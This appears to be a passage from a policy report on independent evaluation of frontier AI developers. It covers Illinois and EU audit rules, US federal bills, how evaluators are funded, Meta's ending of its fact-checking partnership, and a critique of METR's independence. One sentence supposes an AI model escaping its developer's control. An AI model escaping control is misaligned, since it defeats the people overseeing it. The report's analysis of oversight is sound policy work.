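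The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those required of large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Under the European law, a platform that doesn't get a fully positive audit has one month to say what it will change or justify making no changes. Illinois requires the auditor to make recommendations but does not require the company to respond to them.

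Auditors also need frank answers from staff. The Illinois Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to the outside auditor. An employee who fears being dismissed for talking to an evaluator, as Korbak believes happened at OpenAI, would have to look for protection in other laws.

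### Federal proposals in December 2026

No federal law required outside evaluation of AI models at the beginning of December 2026, but two proposals from that summer included licensed evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe a June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would make CAISI the main body licensing organisations to assess leading models for catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July with support from both parties, licensed evaluators would assess large developers every six months.

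*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals as of December 4, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
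- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act would give pre-launch findings much more force, because officials could use them to decide whether a launch goes ahead. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would no longer need a company's invitation, but they would be government staff, and an administration that opposed regulation could tell them to do little.

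### Outside evaluation under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", including with adversarial tests. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Act lets developers use their own staff for this testing.

Developers can sign the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, with two exceptions. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Since few people can do this work, companies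 may be able to use the second exception often.

After release, signatories must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, and must not retaliate against those who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. These requirements cover much of the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed. Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from outside evaluators or an explanation of why there are none. The AI Office may therefore learn of a finding that the public never sees.

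The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or order it off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

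An outside evaluator can't order any of this, but its findings can lead the AI Office to act. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can send it a formal alert about a risk. If METR published evidence that a model could escape its developer's control, the panel could cite it in an alert, and the office could then run its own tests. The office would have to establish the facts for itself, which protects developers from mistaken findings but takes time.

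Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. It must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in another way.

### Promises without a regulator

OpenAI and Anthropic have also made voluntary promises about outside evaluation, including a loosely worded pledge to work with outsiders in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

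The code of practice is voluntary too, but signatories that don't use an outside evaluator have to explain why to a regulator. A company that signed the Paris Call can decide for itself that testing was not appropriate. Laws against misleading statements can make a voluntary promise partly enforceable. In Illinois, for example, a developer may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it announced that outsiders had tested all its models when they had not, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to test "where appropriate".

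Voluntary arrangements start sooner. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, more than a year before the first audits in Illinois.

### The case for legal backing

Legal backing helps most with companies that don't care about their reputation among evaluators. DeepSeek and Mistral ignored the AI Safety Index's survey with little apparent consequence. A company also can't withdraw from a compulsory audit without breaking the law, so auditors have less reason to soften their reports to keep access.

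Josephine Schwab's *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* makes a detailed case for compulsory assessment. New York's RAISE Act only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, so hiring a careless consultant satisfies it as easily as hiring a rigorous evaluator. Schwab wants the state to accredit assessors and prevent confidentiality agreements from blocking disclosure of findings to regulators. Assessments would take place before some large training runs, periodically after release, and after serious incidents.

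Schwab supports the argument with failures in other industries. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning consulting fees from it.

The Boeing and Enron cases are stronger evidence for making evaluators independent than for making evaluation mandatory. Boeing already needed government certification and American law already required Enron to have an audit, but the people doing these checks depended on the companies. A state that required AI evaluation without requiring independent evaluators could repeat the same failure.

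Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. This public support doesn't show whether any particular law would work.

### Capture, box-ticking and caution

Industry could gain too much influence over the rules. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few leading companies, and that evaluators increasingly work inside those companies on terms the companies set. If legislators copy current practice, they may make those terms permanent. California's law requires the state to consult engineers from competing AI companies along with safety experts. The engineers know a great deal about testing, but they would help set the standards for the people who evaluate their employers.

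The box-ticking objection applies most clearly to Illinois, where auditors mainly check whether a company did what its framework promised. Suppose one company promises to pause training if a model passes a specific test of hacking ability, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". The first could fail an audit over one late decision, while the second could pass every year without ever pausing. Schwab makes the same point about New York, where breaking one's own framework is also a violation.

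To deal with this, Schwab proposes that assessors also repeat the company's tests of what its models can do, attack its safeguards, and judge whether its framework is good enough to control the risks. Schwab considers the last probably the most important and also the hardest, because no authoritative standard exists for judging a framework. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those cover financial records and internal controls much better than the behaviour of AI models.

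Evaluators may also become more cautious once their findings can lead to penalties. METR was able to write that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold in its own policy because the statement had no direct legal effect. Under a law like the one in Illinois, the same statement could be used as evidence that a company had broken its framework. Because any estimate of the speed-up is so uncertain, an auditor's lawyers might well advise leaving it out. The Illinois auditor only has to say whether the company "substantially complied", which makes it easy to avoid a difficult judgement. Company staff may also speak less freely to someone whose notes could be used in court.

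The evidence so far doesn't measure how large this effect would be for AI. American accident investigation offers one way to reduce the effect. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to provide evidence, but it can only recommend changes. Federal law bars lawyers from using its final accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so victims have to prove their case from the underlying facts. Connecticut has done almost the reverse, by making access voluntary and giving the evaluator's approval value in court.

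An AI law modelled on accident investigation would compel companies to provide access and publish findings, but keep the evaluator's opinions out of damages suits. This approach seems better suited to questions such as how fast AI is accelerating research, where competent people can interpret the same data differently. It suits simple factual questions less well, such as whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. An auditor needs little courage to report that a test wasn't run, and a regulator can reasonably penalize the company for not running it.

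## Who pays evaluators and what happens when a company withdraws

Where no law requires an audit, a company can withdraw the access it has given an evaluator. If the company also pays the evaluator, the work and the income can stop together, as happened to Meta's American fact-checkers in 2025.

### The end of Meta's US partnership

On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta would replace its U.S. fact-checkers with Community Notes. He called the checkers "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's new head of global affairs, argued in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that the checkers' biases had influenced what they chose to check and how. He also complained that Meta's system had put labels on legitimate political speech and reduced its reach.

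Donald Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, took office 13 days later. When a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump answered "probably".

Fact-checkers from around the world replied in an open letter to Zuckerberg. They pointed out that Meta, not the checkers, decided what happened to a post after they rated it, and that Meta had required its partners to follow a strict code of nonpartisanship.

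The checkers were right about who imposed the penalties. Kaplan's complaint about selection is harder to test, because checkers did choose which claims to examine. Even a large imbalance in labels would not prove bias, since one side may share more false material than the other. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mosleh, Yang and colleagues found that Twitter users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags before the 2020 election linked to more low-quality news sites than users who had shared pro-Biden ones, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the sites. Neither Zuckerberg nor Kaplan gave figures on how often the checkers' ratings had been wrong or one-sided.

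Meta could end the programme without showing that the checkers had done anything wrong, so it didn't need such figures. Several of its American partners told WIRED they had learned of the decision from the announcement. The US programme closed in early April.

### What the fact-checkers lost and kept

The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 137 organisations in 2023 and found that their income came mainly from Meta's fact-checking programme and grants. Meta said it had spent more than $100 million on fact-checking since 2016. Alan Duke, editor-in-chief of Lead Stories, one of the American partners, told WIRED that his organisation had other income and did most of its work abroad. It would still lose experienced journalists whose work Meta had funded.

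Other funders were also cutting support. The US government froze most foreign aid in January 2025, which cut off grants to fact-checkers in poorer countries. That October, Full Fact, a British charity, said Google had ended support worth more than £1 million a year. Because several funders left in the same year, it is hard to say how many of the lost jobs were due to Meta.

The American fact-checkers also lost their labels on posts, which no donor could replace. They kept their websites, archives and certificates and could still publish, but to a much smaller audience.

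The partnership continued in other countries, including those of the European Union, where Meta was still attaching tens of millions of labels in 2025. Its future in these countries is uncertain. On September 9, 2026, Meta announced that it was testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America as a step towards replacing its professional checkers across the region. It gave no timeline, according to The Straits Times.

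The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, objected the next day. It said notes could not replace fact-checking, partly because they often rely on fact-checkers' work. If Meta stops funding fact-checkers in the region and they close, volunteers will have fewer articles to cite.

The board could criticise Meta partly because of how Meta funds it. Kalkar and colleagues describe an irrevocable trust, which initially received $130 million over six years. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and trustees must agree before anyone ends one early. Meta therefore can't punish a critical statement by cancelling next month's payment. But the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust, and Meta doesn't have to follow the board's advice on Community Notes.

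### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment changes what an evaluator reports comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers made four changes over two years:

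- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the readings, which are called back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit on particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were inventing numbers rather than measuring badly.

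Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly for the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the system rather than from choosing more honest auditors.

The plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had been the heaviest polluters. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state.

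The regulator could order a plant to close or have its electricity and water cut off, and it concentrated its harshest penalties on the worst polluters. Those plants therefore had reason to fear an honest report. The experiment shows that independent payment and checking can make evaluators more honest, but it does not show that an honest report changes a company's conduct when no regulator can act on it.

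It also tested the four changes together, so the researchers couldn't tell how much each contributed. Back-checks may be hard to copy in AI, because a second technician can measure the same chimney a few days later and get a similar number, but there is no single measurement to repeat for a question such as how fast Anthropic's research is moving. Back-checks would work better for narrower questions, such as how often a particular attack gets past a particular version of a model's safeguards.

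### Where AI evaluators get their money

AI evaluators draw on several kinds of support, and each gives someone a different hold over them.

| Support | Who can end it | Main risk to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The developer | Evaluators go easy on a customer to win more work |
| Donations | The donors | Donors' investments or opinions influence the work |
| Government contracts | The government | Political priorities decide what gets tested |
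| Free use of models | The developer | Evaluators need the developer's goodwill to keep testing |
| A compulsory levy on developers | Legislators | Companies lobby over the rate and the rules |

Fees are the most obvious problem. Kalkar and colleagues compare them with the fees banks paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked a rating could go to another agency. But an evaluator without income can't hire the people it needs. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay and also presents a conflict of interest policy.

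*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate its models, although Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement in September 2026 that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding yet exists for this purpose. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead a team that attacks the models, assesses their alignment and tests their safeguards. Anthropic wrote that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

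Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it helps other businesses adopt AI. A report that made Claude look unsafe could therefore embarrass Accenture as well as Anthropic. A month later, Anthropic said that evaluators should, among other things, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture's size does not solve the problem of financial dependence. It earns about $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic paid it $200 million annually, that would be less than 0.3% of its revenue. But Enron's fees were also less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue in 2000. A large firm may hardly notice the loss of one client, but the people who work for that client may lose their jobs or promotions.

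METR relies mainly on donations instead of charging fees. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a fund housed at the conference organiser TED), charitable foundations, employees of the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract to advise the European Union's AI Office on measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs, as long as they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. METR now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It also says that if it can't remove a conflict of interest, it discloses the conflict in the affected assessment.

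Donations may also bias an evaluator. Some donors support METR because they fear that people will lose control of AI, and a series of reassuring reports might disappoint them. Developers have the opposite incentive, so an evaluator supported by both would be less likely to lean consistently towards the company, though it would not necessarily be neutral.

Donations are also small compared with company money. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Anthropic's planned investment alone averages at least $200 million a year, 40 times as much. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree because AI companies' salaries had risen so much.

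Free use of models is partly a gift and partly something evaluators need for their work. METR uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing it would affect more than the tests of one company's models. An evaluator could pay the public price instead, but this could be expensive for the longest tasks, which can use a great many tokens, and unreleased models have no public price.

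Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory levy that resembles the Gujarat arrangement. Companies would pay into a fund on a sliding scale, and an administrator would choose the evaluator. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but could not pick a friendlier one. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing an agreed plan, with no bonus for a good result or for finding more failures. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto.

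If five developers each had annual revenue of $10 billion, a levy of 0.05% of revenue would bring the fund $25 million a year, enough for five lines of work on the scale METR described.

Listed companies in the United States already have to pay fees that fund the body overseeing financial auditors. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and keeps its funders off the committees that review research. In 2000 the institute largely confirmed earlier studies, disputed by industry critics, that linked air pollution to deaths. This suggests that company-funded research can produce findings the companies don't welcome if they don't control how researchers spend the money.

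### SE Gyges's case against METR

SE Gyges criticized METR's independence on September 16, 2026, days after Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside Anthropic. Gyges gave four reasons for thinking that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

Gyges considers METR's social ties to AI companies' staff its most serious conflict of interest. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from evaluating these companies, because those rules treat an auditor who has lived with or dated someone at the client as conflicted. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

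METR is also small. It told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The six people METR later placed at Anthropic would be about a sixth of METR's reported staff.

Gyges's third objection concerns money. Free tokens are worth money, even if METR would never sell them. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to Coefficient Giving, through a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving is a charitable funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected RAND to pass the money to METR, but admits having no proof.

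Anthropic could expel METR at any time. Gyges thinks Anthropic should at least have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable oversight powers.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, in its October 2026 terms, Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications and promised to demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But the terms do not stop Anthropic from ending METR's access, and METR described a broader right to redact for its November assessment.

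METR's conduct is better evidence than its contract that social ties don't keep it from criticizing companies. It has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, most recently over the company's early warning threshold, so these ties evidently don't prevent disagreement. They could still affect which problems METR looks for and how hard it presses, and nobody can tell that from its reports.

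If Cotra is right that the science is too immature for anyone to verify companies' safety claims, replacing METR's staff with strangers from an accounting firm would remove the friendships, but evaluators would still lack reliable methods.

Gyges also accuses Amodei of trying to sabotage oversight, but the evidence about METR's friendships, staff and funding doesn't establish that. Although METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, it can still embarrass Anthropic and inform people who have power over the company. That gives it some influence, where Gyges allows it none, though whether it counts as a "meaningful check" depends on how much one expects from the phrase.

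### What an evaluator keeps after a developer leaves

If Anthropic stopped cooperating with METR, METR would keep its staff and most of its budget, because Anthropic pays for neither. It would also keep the tests it wrote and could run them on any Claude model that customers can buy. Accenture's team would be in a worse position, because the company it evaluates funds it.

If Anthropic withdrew, METR would lose access to unreleased models, internal records and conversations with staff. Its confidentiality obligations would presumably continue, so it could not warn the public by publishing everything it had learned. It would also have no way to find out whether Anthropic had fixed weaknesses that METR had reported privately.

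A favourable report stays online after the evaluator has left, so the company can keep citing it while its models and safeguards change. An evaluator could guard against this by adding a dated notice to each report when access ends, stating that it can no longer confirm the findings.

When the partnership closed, fact-checkers lost the means of putting their old articles in front of readers, even though the articles were still accurate. AI evaluators would have the opposite problem if a company withdrew, because they would keep their audience but lose the evidence for their next report.

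### Raising the price of leaving

An evaluator can't force a developer to stay, but it can arrange the work so that leaving costs the developer something.

When several developers take part in the same assessment, a company that leaves has to explain why its rivals stayed. It faces this pressure only if outsiders know which companies began, but METR's 2026 pilot let companies leave without the public being told. Under the timetable in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a company could have read its own bad results in METR's private report and then withdrawn as if it had never taken part. Including several developers also carries the risk that they will jointly press to remove a condition they all dislike.

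Fixed terms would protect an evaluator if a developer suddenly changed its mind. The developer could agree to two years of access and put the whole fee, or a set amount of model use, into a trust at the start. Leaving early would then save it no money. A court could enforce the payment more easily than the cooperation, since a company that didn't want to help could answer questions slowly and send poorly informed employees to interviews.

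Public notice of withdrawal is easy to arrange. A contract might require 60 days' warning and let the evaluator announce the withdrawal, list its unfinished work and publish the company's reasons beside its own account. American fact-checkers had no such notice period before Meta's announcement. With one, they could at least have told readers and looked for other funders before the news broke.

These conditions may discourage some developers from joining. A company that is unsure whether it can trust an evaluator will hesitate to sign for two years, so a short trial that either side can leave quietly, like METR's pilot, is reasonable for a first assessment. Quiet exits are much harder to justify once a company has begun to advertise its evaluator as a reason for the public to trust the company.

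A developer gains less by withdrawing if evaluators can run tests without its permission, because some scrutiny continues. An evaluator that spends part of its budget on testing public products keeps its methods current and can still compare a company that has left with those that stayed. Agence France-Presse's US bureau kept checking Instagram posts after Meta ended the American partnership, and Indicator later used those checks to assess Community Notes. Meta could not prevent this because both the posts and the checks were public.
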